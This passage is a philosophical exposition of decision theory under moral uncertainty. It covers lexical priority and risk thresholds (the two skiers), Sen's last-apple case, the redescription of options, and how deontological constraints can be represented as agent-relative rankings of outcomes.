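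Vectors rank the drugs correctly, because the expected first components are −0.2, −0.01 and a number very close to 0. But they also rank letting the friend suffer above driving to the pharmacy. If the drive has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, its vector is (−0.0000001, 0), which ranks below (0, −1), the vector for staying at home. The result would be the same if a million friends had headaches. Almost any two acts differ slightly in how likely they are to cause a death, so the second component would hardly ever matter. Someone choosing between two ice cream shops would have to go to the one with the safer route, whatever flavours it sold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this approach "implausibly fanatical".

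Huemer argues that every lexical view has trouble with risk. Suppose that one must never break a promise, whatever the consequences. If any chance of breaking one is unacceptable, every act is wrong, because any act might break a promise the person has forgotten. If the rule applies only when she is certain that an act would break a promise, it will almost never apply. Parfit's view has the same difficulty. Almost anyone has a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training, so if every chance counts, all charitable money should go to art schools. If only certainty counts, masterpieces never affect anyone's decision, because no donation is sure to produce one.

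An absolutist, who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences, might avoid these results by limiting the prohibition to intentional harm. A pilot who bombs an arms depot may be sure that he isn't trying to kill civilians, even though he can't be sure that none will die. Huemer replies that people can be wrong about their own intentions, but he regards another problem as more serious. If intentionally harming an aggressor is permissible but intentionally harming an innocent person is not, someone will have to decide what to do about a target who is probably but not certainly an aggressor.

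### The two skiers

The natural answer is to set a threshold, so that the prohibition applies only if the chance of violating it is high enough. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, devised a well-known case against this idea. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He believes that he ought to shoot a skier who intends to kill, but that he must never shoot one who is unaware of the danger.

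Suppose his threshold is 5%, and that each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. He may shoot the first skier, and he may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784

The risk of 7.84% is over the threshold, so he may not shoot both. More generally, if each skier is innocent with probability p, the combined risk is 2p − p², which can exceed a threshold even when p does not.

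The marksman might say that he makes two decisions and should judge each one separately. But suppose he can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act would carry a 7.84% risk, which the threshold forbids. It is hard to believe that he is permitted to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

Some absolutists think it is permissible to kill even an innocent person who threatens others, so Huemer prefers an example from criminal justice. Suppose it is always wrong to punish an innocent person knowingly, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most a thousandth of the threshold. With a threshold of 5%, that is one in 20,000, which is far stricter than any real court could manage. If every convicted defendant had exactly this chance of innocence, the 1,026th conviction would still take the combined risk over 5%. Counting risks together would therefore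 rule out criminal justice in any large society. Counting them separately for each juror would also be odd, because the evidence needed to convict would depend on how many earlier trials the jurors had sat through.

### Thresholds for persons and for choices

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* that the threshold applies to each person separately. They argue that the prohibition rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 4% risk of wrongful death whether or not the marksman also shoots the other, so neither has a stronger objection when he shoots both, whether with one bullet or two.

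This deals with the original case, but the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. Huemer also shows that a limit for each person can lead to terrible choices. With a threshold of 10%, a soldier in a just war may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, even if doing so would end the war. But he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people, if that would save many more lives. No inhabitant faces more than a 10% risk, although a million of them are certain to die. This is a serious objection to relying on the individual limit alone. A theory could also restrict the total number of deaths, but it would then have to weigh that total against the individual risks.

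Any threshold also raises the question of why it should be 5% and not 4% or 6%. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), derives one from a principle that most decision theorists accept. Imagine a man with tickets to a big game who thinks he may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. From best to worst, the possible outcomes are that he keeps a promise, that he made none and enjoys the game, that he made none and paints anyway, and that he breaks a promise. If the chance that he promised is exactly one half, his chances of doing at least as well as each outcome are as follows:

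| Result at least as good as | If he paints | If he goes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |
| enjoying the game with no promise | 50% | 50% |
| painting with no promise | 100% | 50% |
| breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level and more likely to reach some, a relation called stochastic dominance. He therefore has no good reason to choose the game, however much worse he thinks it is to break a promise than to miss the match. If the chance that he promised falls to 49%, the second row changes to 49% for painting and 51% for the game, and painting no longer dominates. The threshold of one half therefore follows from the comparison, and nobody has to choose it.

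The principle is far too lenient for some prohibitions, since a judge shouldn't convict a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats it as a minimum that stricter principles may supplement. In the skier case, he argues that the marksman faces two choices even when he fires one bullet, because he can decide separately whether to shoot each skier. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he has one choice, and the combined risk counts. Whether he may fire the bullet then depends on whether he could have fired two, which Tarsney admits is a drawback of his view.

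### Ignoring the smallest risks

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) keeps lexical priority but proposes applying it only to possibilities probable enough to take seriously. The driver can then ignore the chance of a fatal accident, so her friend's headache counts again. The cut-off can vary with the stakes and the time she has to decide.

The difficulty is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. If the marksman ignores outcomes with a probability below 5%, he could list the results of shooting both skiers like this:

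- Both are guilty: 92.16%
- Only the first is innocent: 3.84%
- Only the second is innocent: 3.84%
- Both are innocent: 0.16%

The last three fall below the cut-off, so he may shoot. But if he describes the same facts by combining those three into one outcome, that at least one skier is innocent, its probability is 7.84% and he may not shoot.

Smith raises this objection with a pile of ten million pills, ten of which are poisonous and the rest painkillers. If the cut-off is one in five million, the chance of handing a friend some poisonous pill is too high to ignore, but the chance of handing over any particular poisonous pill is low enough to ignore. The most detailed description treats every pill, including each painkiller, as a separate outcome. Every outcome then falls below the cut-off, so none is left to evaluate. Lee-Stronach anticipates this last problem and suggests comparing each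 outcome's probability with that of the most likely one, so that at least one outcome always remains. But Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still reverse the verdict.

Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability, and use probabilities to weigh the rest. Splitting an outcome into smaller ones divides its probability among them but doesn't divide its abnormality, which makes the theory more stable. However, someone must judge which accidents are abnormal, and people may find that harder to agree on than the odds. Smith argues only that decision theory can be extended to represent lexical priority, not that anything really has it.

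### Finite weights and capped benefits

Huemer thinks it is better to give up lexical priority. He proposes that if the certainty of doing wrong provides a reason of weight W against an act, a probability p of doing wrong provides a reason of weight p × W. W can be very large, so that only an extreme benefit would justify the act.

Seth Lazar has developed a similar approach for deontologists, who believe that some acts can be wrong even when they would have the best consequences. *In dubious battle* (2017) considers a threshold modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt as one of two ways to apply deontological principles to killing. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues that the central ideas of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off. He defends a version of expected utility theory modified to allow for other features of deontological morality, such as permission to do less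 than the best.

Finite weights remove the contradiction in the skier case because the theory then adds up risks and benefits, with no threshold for the total to cross. Suppose each life saved counts for 1 and killing an innocent skier counts for −100. One shot then has a value of 10 − (0.04 × 100) = 6. Two shots have a value of 12, and so does one bullet that hits both skiers. But these numbers also imply that the marksman should shoot a skier he knows to be innocent if that would save more than a hundred people. Tarsney complains that such a theory loses most of what made deontology distinctive.

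*Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) considers how someone who puts a life above any number of headaches should choose under risk. One way to avoid the marksman's exchange rate under certainty is to cap the value of the lesser good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person counts for −1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify a certain killing, but saving enough lives could justify a risk of killing of up to 10%. This is an ordinary utility function that satisfies continuity. A person can therefore be absolutist about certain outcomes and still have an exchange rate under risk. For example, someone who would refuse to kill for ice cream may still drive to get it, despite the small risk of killing someone on the way.

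Suppose that, under the cap, one headache has a utility of −1, two −1½, three −1¾, and so on towards −2. The tenth person's headache then adds only 1/512 as much as the first person's, although it hurts just as much. Smith objects that this treats the wellbeing of different people unequally. A person whose benefits are already close to the cap would also refuse almost any gamble with them, however many more lives she might save. Huemer's finite weights can count every headache equally, but then enough headaches would outweigh a death. Someone who rejects both results has to give up continuity and deal with the problems of small risks.

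Some deontologists reject the whole calculation because it leaves out wrongs that hurt nobody. If a driver recklessly endangers a cyclist but misses him, they may think she has still wronged him. In standard expected utility theory, the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how likely the alternatives were, so a lucky escape counts the same as a drive that was safe all along. A higher penalty for killing would favor more cautious choices, but it wouldn't distinguish the two drives once both had ended safely.

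### Uncertainty about which moral view is right

People can also be unsure which considerations have priority in the first place. Many philosophers who work on this problem recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, where the choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the moral reasons for choosing it. If P(T₁) is a person's confidence in a moral theory T₁, and c₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory, then

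EC(A) = c₁(A)P(T₁) + c₂(A)P(T₂) + … + cₙ(A)P(Tₙ)

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates this with a lottery winner who can give her money to an effective charity or to her family:

| Option | Do the most good (40% confidence) | Favour family (60% confidence) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 1,000 | 40 | 424 |
| Family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

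She should give to charity, although she thinks the other theory is more likely. This makes sense if more is at stake on the first theory, but there may be no fact about how the two scales compare. Interval scales have no fixed unit, so multiplying both of the second theory's numbers by 100 leaves its judgements unchanged. The totals become 2,800 for charity and 3,604 for family, which reverses the recommendation.

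Even if the scales were comparable, one extreme theory could determine the choice. Suppose the winner has 0.1% confidence in a theory on which giving to charity is a betrayal with a value of −1,000,000 and giving to family has a value of 0. If her confidence in the other two theories shrinks in proportion, the expected choiceworthiness of charity falls to about −576, and she should give to her family because of a theory she is almost certain is false. Philosophers call this swamping. It arises from the same sensitivity to stakes that makes it reasonable to wear a seat belt when a crash is unlikely. Infinite values would be worse, because an option with a value of plus infinity on one theory and minus infinity on another would have an undefined expected choiceworthiness.

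One way to avoid swamping is to act on whichever theory seems most probable and ignore the rest. But this would let someone with 49% confidence that a species of animal has moral standing inflict massive harm on its members for a slight human benefit. Another way is to adjust the scales so that every theory has the same variance over all possible options, which limits the influence of any theory that uses large numbers. This requires weighting an infinite set of options, and no weighting is obviously the right one. It also doesn't help with the Ten Commandments, which, as Makins observes, forbid acts without giving degrees of choiceworthiness.

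Makins proposes that the lottery winner ask how much she would want each option if a given theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. Her own preferences then provide the common scale, and they may be less extreme than the theory's numbers. The exchange rate between moral theories therefore depends partly on what she wants. Two people with the same moral beliefs and the same confidence in each could reach different decisions because one cares more about doing what is right. Makins accepts this because he is asking what it is rational for someone to do given her aims, and a person can be rational without being especially conscientious.

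## Rule-following choices and the redescription of options

Lexical priority mostly causes trouble for a utility function when there is risk. Some rules of conduct cause trouble even without it, because what they forbid depends on which other options are available. The economist Amartya Sen gave the standard example in his presidential address to the Econometric Society, published in 1993. A fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple left. She would enjoy the apple but leaves it for somebody else. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

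### The last apple

Let x stand for taking nothing, y for taking a particular apple and z for taking another one. If C(S) is what the guest chooses from a menu S, her choices are

C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

These choices violate contraction consistency, the condition that whatever a person chooses from a larger set she must also choose from any smaller set that contains it. The condition seems hard to deny. If the tallest pupil in a school is in class 4B, she must be the tallest pupil in 4B, because sending the other classes home doesn't make anyone taller. The violation goes as follows:

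1. The guest chooses y from {x, y, z}.
2. The menu {x, y} is the same menu without z, and it still contains y.
3. Contraction consistency therefore requires her to choose y from {x, y}.
4. She chooses only x.

No preference ordering of the three options yields both choices. If she always picks something that ranks at least as high as everything else on the menu, her choice from the fuller basket requires y ≽ x, but she shows that x ≻ y when she leaves the single apple. No utility function can represent both choices either, since it would need u(y) ≥ u(x) and u(x) > u(y). Giving up transitivity wouldn't help, because the two requirements conflict over a single pair.

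Sen saw nothing inconsistent in the guest's behaviour. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote him asking whether choices can be consistent or inconsistent "on purely internal grounds", without reference to what the chooser is trying to do. The example suggests that they can't. Suppose another guest makes the same two choices but only wants to eat as much fruit as possible. He makes a mistake when he leaves the single apple. A third guest believes in leaving the last apple but takes it anyway. She satisfies contraction consistency because she takes an apple from each basket, but she does so only by breaking her own rule.

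In Sen's second example, the menu carries information. Someone would rather have tea at a distant acquaintance's house than stay at home, but when the acquaintance offers cocaine as well, she stays at home. These choices also violate contraction consistency, but Bossert and Suzumura show that ordinary preferences over consequences can explain them. She ranks tea in a drug-free house first, staying at home second, tea in a house where people take cocaine third, and taking cocaine last. She learns from the offer that people take cocaine in the house, so she changes her mind about the tea. The dinner guest learns nothing of this sort from a second apple, which only allows her to take one without depriving the next person.

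### Rules and menu-dependent rankings

One way to represent the guest, used by Bossert and Suzumura, is to keep her liking for apples separate from her rule. They list forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that the rule doesn't allow from that menu. Her list has one entry, taking y from {x, y}. What she chooses must be at least as good as everything the rule allows, but not necessarily as good as what it forbids. If she likes y best, z next and x (taking nothing) least, this representation gives the choices she actually makes.

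Another way is to let her ranking change with the menu. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choosing, including who does the choosing, and that suitably menu-dependent preferences can produce the same choices as a self-imposed rule. The ranking for each menu places every forbidden option below every permitted one and otherwise keeps her original order, so the top option is the best one the rule permits.

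| Menu | Options the rule allows | Her favourite among them | Menu-dependent ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | x | x ≻ y |
| x, y, z | x, y, z | y | y ≻ z ≻ x |

The last two columns always match, so her choices can't show which account is true of her. In one account, she likes the apple as much as ever but thinks she shouldn't take it. In the other, her ranking changes from one basket to the next, with no explanation of the change. Suppose her host says, "Do finish the apples." If she was following a rule against depriving others, we can expect her to take the last one. The menu-dependent ranking gives us no reason to expect this, and a theorist would have to write a new ranking for this situation.

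### Splitting an option in two

The usual repair keeps a single ordering and changes the list of options. Taking the last apple becomes a different option from taking an apple and leaving one behind. The guest's ranking is then

| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| Taking an apple and leaving another | 2 |
| Taking nothing | 1 |
| Taking the last apple | 0 |

The options of a person who won't take the last apple can be redescribed to include how many apples she leaves. With one apple in the basket, she can leave one or none, and she takes nothing. With two, she can leave two or one, and she takes an apple. Contraction consistency no longer applies to this pair of choices, because she can't take an apple and leave one when the basket holds only one. Philosophers have used this kind of redescription to rewrite whole moral theories, including their prohibitions, as rankings of outcomes.

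The repair also works on apparent cycles. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) tells a version of Sen's story in which a host offers two desserts and keeps the one her guest leaves. The guest picks a big apple over an orange, the orange over a small apple, and then, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. The guest's choices form a cycle unless we distinguish taking the small apple and leaving the orange from taking the small apple and leaving the big one.

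Redescription does have a drawback. A preference ordering must be complete, so the guest with the fruit basket has to rank taking the last apple against taking one of two apples. No basket can offer her that choice, because it would have to hold both exactly one apple and exactly two. An economist who follows Samuelson and defines preference by choice therefore can't say what this part of her ranking consists in. Someone who thinks of preferences as judgements has less trouble, because people can compare things they will never have to choose between.

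### The emptiness charge

The philosopher John Broome asked of this strategy, "Where will it all end?" The collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and pays for each exchange. She could claim that getting A instead of B is a different option from getting A instead of C, and do the same for the other stamps. If we assign a utility of 1 to "A instead of B", "B instead of C" and "C instead of A", and 0 to the other three options, her ranking is complete and transitive. She then maximises utility every time she trades, but still loses thirty cents each round.

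The same trick works for any choices. A theorist can add to each option's description the menu it came from, then assign a utility of 1 to the options a person chose and 0 to the rest. No option then appears on more than one menu, so she can never choose inconsistently. Broome's emptiness problem is that transitivity and contraction consistency are still conditions of the theory, but no behaviour could violate them.

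Forbidden pairs lead to the same result if a theorist can choose the rule after seeing the choices, because she could say that the rule forbids everything the person didn't take and that the person is indifferent among the options it allows. Bossert and Suzumura avoid this by taking the rule as given. Suppose we know that the guest's only rule is never to take the last fruit of its kind. She takes an apple from a basket of two apples and two pears, but when somebody adds a third pear, she takes one of the original pears instead. The rule allows every fruit in both baskets, so it can't explain the switch.

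Redescriptions also vary in how much they rule out. If the guest cares about leaving an apple for someone else, we can predict that she will take one from a basket of three or of ten, but if we know only how she ranks "an apple from a basket of two", we can predict nothing about a basket of three. We can therefore reasonably ask whether a new description also fits choices it wasn't introduced to explain. But a good fit doesn't make the choices rational. If a collector reversed her ranking of stamps every Tuesday, her choices would be easy to predict, but most people would still want to know her reason for the reversal.

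### Maurice's holidays

Broome made the problem harder with an example in which the redescription has some appeal. Maurice chooses between pairs of holidays. Offered home or Rome, he stays at home. Offered Rome or mountaineering, he goes to Rome. Offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering. Writing H, R and M for the three, we get

H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H

which violates transitivity. But Maurice has an explanation. In Mamou's account of the case, he enjoys looking cultured when he picks Rome over the mountains, and he doesn't want to look like a coward by refusing to go mountaineering and staying at home. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome involves no cowardice. If we write Hr for staying at home when he could have gone to Rome and Hm for staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, his ranking is

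Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm

This is a valid ordering, and it yields all three of his choices. The question is whether he is entitled to it when the stamp collector isn't entitled to hers.

Broome suggested two ways to limit redescription. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the risk of looking like a coward gives Maurice no good reason to care which trip he turned down, then Hr and Hm are the same outcome, H, and his preferences are cyclic. The other is to let him draw any distinctions he likes but require him to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing makes it rational to prefer one. Then Hm ∼ Hr, and since Hr ≻ R and R ≻ M, transitivity requires Hm ≻ M. But when offered mountaineering or home, he chooses mountaineering, so he is still irrational.

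Both proposals allow the dinner guest to distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two, because taking the last one leaves someone else without. Neither allows the stamp collector a similar distinction, at least if it makes no difference to her which stamp she gave up. Maurice is harder to classify. Someone who thinks that courage matters, or that it is sensible to care about looking brave, will let him treat the option as two, but someone who considers this mere vanity may not.

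### Judging reasons before ascribing preferences

Broome's proposals keep transitivity from being empty, but they involve decision theory in disputes about what is worth caring about, which is a problem for anyone who wants it to stay out of them. David Hume claimed in the eighteenth century that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than get a scratch on his finger would not be going against reason. Broome calls someone a moderate Humean if she thinks that a combination of preferences can be irrational because it is inconsistent, but that no preference is irrational on its own. Many decision theorists find this view attractive because it lets them treat saints, misers and stamp collectors alike.

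According to Broome, a moderate Humean can't accept a rational requirement of indifference, because it forbids Maurice to prefer Hr to Hm however well that preference fits with his others. But if she rejects the requirement, Maurice can always escape a cycle by splitting an option. In a passage that Mamou quotes from *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome concludes that the moderate Humean will have to accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences", meaning preferences between things a person might actually have to choose between. She must either become an extreme Humean, who allows any pattern of preferences, or stop being a Humean.

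How options are described matters for Hanson's defense of the language of preference, which relies on the idea that moral choices reveal a preference ordering as long as they are consistent. Suppose a nurse withholds the last dose of a scarce drug from a dying patient to give it to someone with a better chance of recovery, but refuses to take a dose away from a patient who has already received it, even though the chances are the same. Her choices are consistent if taking a drug away differs from not giving it, but not if all that matters is who survives. Two observers who disagree about the ethics will therefore disagree about whether she has a preference ordering, and no consistency condition can settle the matter.

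Broome's restriction also has an awkward result when someone's reasons are bad. An employer might hire the more experienced of two men, and the more experienced of two women, but always prefer a man to a more experienced woman. His choices look inconsistent if we describe the candidates only by their experience, but they fit a simple ordering once we include the candidates' sex. Sex gives him no good reason to prefer one candidate to another, so on Broome's first proposal we may not include it. We would then call his choices inconsistent, although he is consistently following an unfair rule. The requirement of indifference deals with him better because it lets us describe what he prefers and then criticise it. An economist trying to predict whom he will hire also needs to include the candidates' sex, however bad the employer's reason for considering it.

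### Interpretation as part of applying a theory

One reply is that nobody can apply a formal theory without interpreting it. Two raindrops that run together on a window become one drop, but this doesn't refute arithmetic, because drops that merge are the wrong things to count. Similarly, the transitivity condition doesn't specify what counts as one option, so anyone who applies it has to decide this first.

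James Dreier defends a view of this kind in *Rational preference* (1996), which starts from the observation that decision theory has no agreed interpretation and that even "utility" and "preference" have no single uncontroversial meaning. He thinks Broome's restrictions go too far. On Mamou's account of Dreier's position, Maurice may split the option of staying at home if he really cares about what he is turning down. To find out whether he does, we ask him to compare mountaineering with Hr, which is staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. He can't be offered this choice, since mountaineering would then be an alternative too. But if he says that he would prefer Hr, his ordinary choices are no longer puzzling. If he merely hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed and didn't care, he is irrational.

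This requires us to judge what Maurice cares about, which we can do without deciding whether he ought to care about it. An interpreter can recognise that the employer cares about the candidates' sex and still think him unjust.

Mamou doubts that Dreier's test picks out the right people. She imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice but for different reasons. Mauricette prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. She has no reason to prefer Hr to mountaineering, so she fails the test, although her choices make sense. Mamou also imagines Alanis, who is like Mauricette but prefers Hr to mountaineering because she so enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome. Alanis passes the test, but for a reason that doesn't explain her cycle.

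Both cases show that the test has to concern the distinction that actually moves the person. For Mauricette, the option to split is Rome. If Rh is going to Rome when she could have stayed at home and Rm is going there when she could have gone to the mountains, her ranking is

Rm ≻ M ≻ H ≻ Rh

and we should ask whether she would prefer Rm to staying at home. Mamou objects that people would then have to check a great many impossible comparisons before they could claim to be rational. This seems less serious than it sounds, because the question only comes up when someone's choices look inconsistent, and she can usually tell us which difference mattered to her.

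Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that decision theory depends on everyday psychology in a similar way. The theory describes a person's attitudes to prospects, such as eating a small apple or an orange, but people want prospects because of the properties they have. Mamou gives the example of John, who wants to go to the cinema but knows that his mother hoped to spend the evening with him and would be disappointed. Going to the cinema attracts him under one description and puts him off under another. In Pettit's view, we can't tell whether two outcomes are the same without knowing which properties move the person, and we have to identify those properties through our ordinary understanding of people because the theory doesn't specify them. Mamou thinks this last step is unsupported and would prefer a separate theory of how to represent a decision.

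Mamou's own answer to Broome is that decision theory always starts from a description meant to include everything the person cares about. A textbook can describe a bet on the colour of a ball by its payoffs alone only on the assumption that the gambler takes no pleasure in the colour itself. Maurice can't claim that both descriptions of his holidays are complete. He is irrational if the three-option description is complete, but not if the four-option one is. Decision theory can be applied to either description, but it doesn't determine which one is right. A moderate Humean can therefore keep transitivity, though Mamou admits that this leaves open whether reason should limit the choice of description.

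Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory might seem to avoid the problem, because it assigns values to propositions, and the value of a vague proposition is the average of its more specific versions, weighted by their probability. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward, then

Des(H) = Des(H and C) × P(C given H) + Des(H and not C) × P(not C given H)

Suppose that Hr, R, M and Hm have values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on an interval scale. If Maurice thinks that staying at home is as likely as not to make him look like a coward, staying at home has a value of 2.5. He would then choose Rome over home and home over mountaineering, the opposite of what he does in both cases. Once he knows which trip is on offer, the probability of looking like a coward becomes 0 if it is Rome and 1 if it is mountaineering, so staying at home is worth 4 or 1 respectively. The theory then matches his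 choices, but only because somebody included cowardice among the propositions.

Interpretation is easiest to accept as harmless when we can find out what a person cares about without looking at the choice in dispute. In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people choose a programme that will save 200 over one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the same programmes are described by the number of deaths, so that 400 people will die under the safe one, most choose the gamble. We could make these answers consistent by treating "200 are saved" and "400 die" as different outcomes. But someone who agrees, on reflection, that both phrases describe the same lives saved and lost has no reason to distinguish them, whereas the dinner guest, if asked, would insist that her distinction matters.

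Filipović (2024) is less optimistic. In *Normative decision theory and reindividuation of the outcomes*, he argues that the existing ways of limiting redescription either permit too much or leave the requirements of rationality without a justification. He proposes that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that those requirements are not universal. We could then keep describing an apple simply as an apple, and say that contraction consistency is a sound requirement for an investor who cares only about money but not for a guest who is trying to leave something for the next person.

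## Prohibitions and permissions as rankings of outcomes

Some philosophers have used redescription to represent whole moral theories as rankings of outcomes, much as it can represent a dinner guest's manners as a preference ordering. Consequentialism, in its simplest form, holds that an act is right exactly when no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialize another theory, we find a ranking of outcomes such that "bring about the highest-ranked outcome" gives the same verdict as the theory on every act. If breaking promises is wrong according to the theory, for example, we treat a broken promise as part of the outcome and rank outcomes that contain one lower. Constraints are hard to represent this way because a constraint prohibits an act even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind.

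### One murder to prevent two

Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, gives a simple case. If Mac doesn't murder Jack, Frank and Hank will each murder a different innocent person. If he does murder Jack, they won't murder anyone. Many people think it would still be wrong for Mac to murder Jack.

If everyone has to use the same ranking and all murders are equally bad, then one murder is better than two, so Mac ought to kill Jack. A consequentialist can avoid this conclusion by denying that the murders are equally bad. Kieran Setiya and Tom Dougherty have suggested a shared ranking on which wrongs committed to prevent similar wrongs are especially bad. Mac's murder could then be worse than the two murders it would prevent combined.

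But another of Nair's cases defeats every shared ranking. If Mary doesn't murder someone, John will, and if John doesn't, Mary will. There are only two possible outcomes:

- w₁: Mary murders someone and John doesn't.
- w₂: John murders someone and Mary doesn't.

The constraint against murder applies to both John and Mary. But if w₁ ranks above w₂, Mary ought to commit murder, and if w₂ ranks above w₁, John ought to. If the outcomes tie, each of them may commit murder. So no single ranking of the outcomes makes murder wrong for both.

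The usual solution, which Sen pioneered in 1982, is to give each person a separate ranking. As a simple illustration, let person i rank outcomes by

uᵢ = −10 × (murders that i commits) − (murders that other people commit)

In Mac's case, this gives the following utilities:

| Outcome | For Mac | For Frank | For Hank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac murders Jack | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| Frank and Hank each murder someone | −2 | −11 | −11 |

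Mac's ranking puts the second outcome higher, so he must not murder Jack. Mary's ranking puts w₂ higher and John's puts w₁ higher, so neither may kill. Philosophers call such rankings agent-relative because they depend on who is choosing. The −10 means that Mac should care much more about not murdering anyone than about stopping other people from murdering, not that the world is worse off when he is the murderer.

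With these numbers, Mac should murder Jack if that would prevent eleven murders. Someone who thinks no number of prevented murders would justify it needs lexical priority or an infinite penalty, both of which have problems with risk. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, prefers finite weights and accepts that preventing hundreds of murders could justify committing one.

### One murder now to prevent more later

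An agent-relative ranking still gives the wrong answer when all the murders would be Mac's own. If murdering one person today were his only way to avoid murdering two tomorrow, his utilities would be −10 and −20, so by that ranking he ought to murder today. Usually he could refrain on both days, which would be better still. The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a case in which the agent no longer has that option. A man has set a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth person and puts the body over it. Most of us would say he must not shoot, even though by shooting he would kill one person instead of five.

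We can fix this by making the ranking depend on the time of the choice as well as the person:

uᵢ,ₜ = −100 × (murders that i commits by acting at time t) − 10 × (i's other murders) − (other people's murders)

Shooting the sixth person now has a utility of −100, while letting the bomb go off has a utility of −50, so he must not shoot.

Representing a prohibition as a ranking of outcomes requires a strange set of preferences. S. Andrew Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that if it is wrong to lie now even to prevent many later lies of one's own, the ranking must treat the present lie as many times worse than any of the later ones, even though the lies may be alike in every respect except timing. Someone who cared ten times as much about not lying on Tuesday as about not lying on Wednesday, and reversed the two at midnight, would seem confused.

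Portmore handles the bomber differently. He takes the constraint to prohibit treating someone as a mere means, which is roughly using a person for some end without her consent when she could reasonably refuse it. The bomber has already treated five people that way, and nothing he does now can change that. Shooting the sixth would mean treating one more person that way, so it ranks lower regardless of when he does it.

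For promises, a penalty on present acts would give the wrong result. In a case Portmore takes from Lopez and colleagues, Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, but discovers that he can keep either his promise to Mark or his promises to Bill and Frank. It seems that he should break his promise to Mark. But if another man, David, had made the promises to Bill and Frank, Joe shouldn't break his own promise so that David could keep those two. It matters whose promises they are, but not which comes first. If Mark were moving on Monday and the others on Friday, then under the formula with the extra penalty, Joe should keep one promise and break two. So we can't use the same formula for every wrong, and we seem to need to know which acts are wrong before we can choose the weights.

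### Brown's conditions

Dreier and Portmore hold that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, asks what a theory must be like to have one. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds that puts all and only the permissible options at the top of every menu. He proves that, for finite menus, this is equivalent to three conditions:

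- Agent neutrality: which options on a menu are permissible doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: every menu has at least one permissible option.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is wrong on some menu, then y is wrong on every menu that contains x.

To construct the ranking, let x ≽ y when x is permissible in a choice between x and y alone. This ranking is complete because there are no dilemmas. To see that it is also transitive, suppose that x ≽ y and y ≽ z, but not x ≽ z.

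1. On the menu {x, z}, x is wrong and z is permissible. By dominance, x is also wrong on {x, y, z}.
2. If y were permissible on {x, y, z}, dominance would make x wrong on {x, y}. But x ≽ y, so x is permissible there. Therefore y is wrong on {x, y, z}.
3. If z were permissible on {x, y, z}, dominance would make y wrong on {y, z}. But y ≽ z, so z is wrong on {x, y, z} too.
4. Every option on {x, y, z} is then wrong, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas.

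Mac's constraint violates agent neutrality. Brown considers whether agent-relative rankings could get around this. Two runners in a race both aim to win, though winning is a different result for each of them. Perhaps, in the same way, everyone ought to maximise a single thing, the good relative to oneself. Brown replies that a single ranking would have to compare one outcome as it is for Mary with another as it is for John. Nobody chooses between being Mary in one world and being John in another, so we could reverse these comparisons without changing any verdict. Many rankings would therefore fit, and there would be no one thing that everybody ought to maximise.

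This is a good objection to the claim that all moral theories tell us to promote the good. It is much less of a problem for a decision theorist, who gives each person their own utility function and doesn't compare utilities between people. She can represent a constraint as part of what Mac prefers without supposing that Frank should prefer the same.

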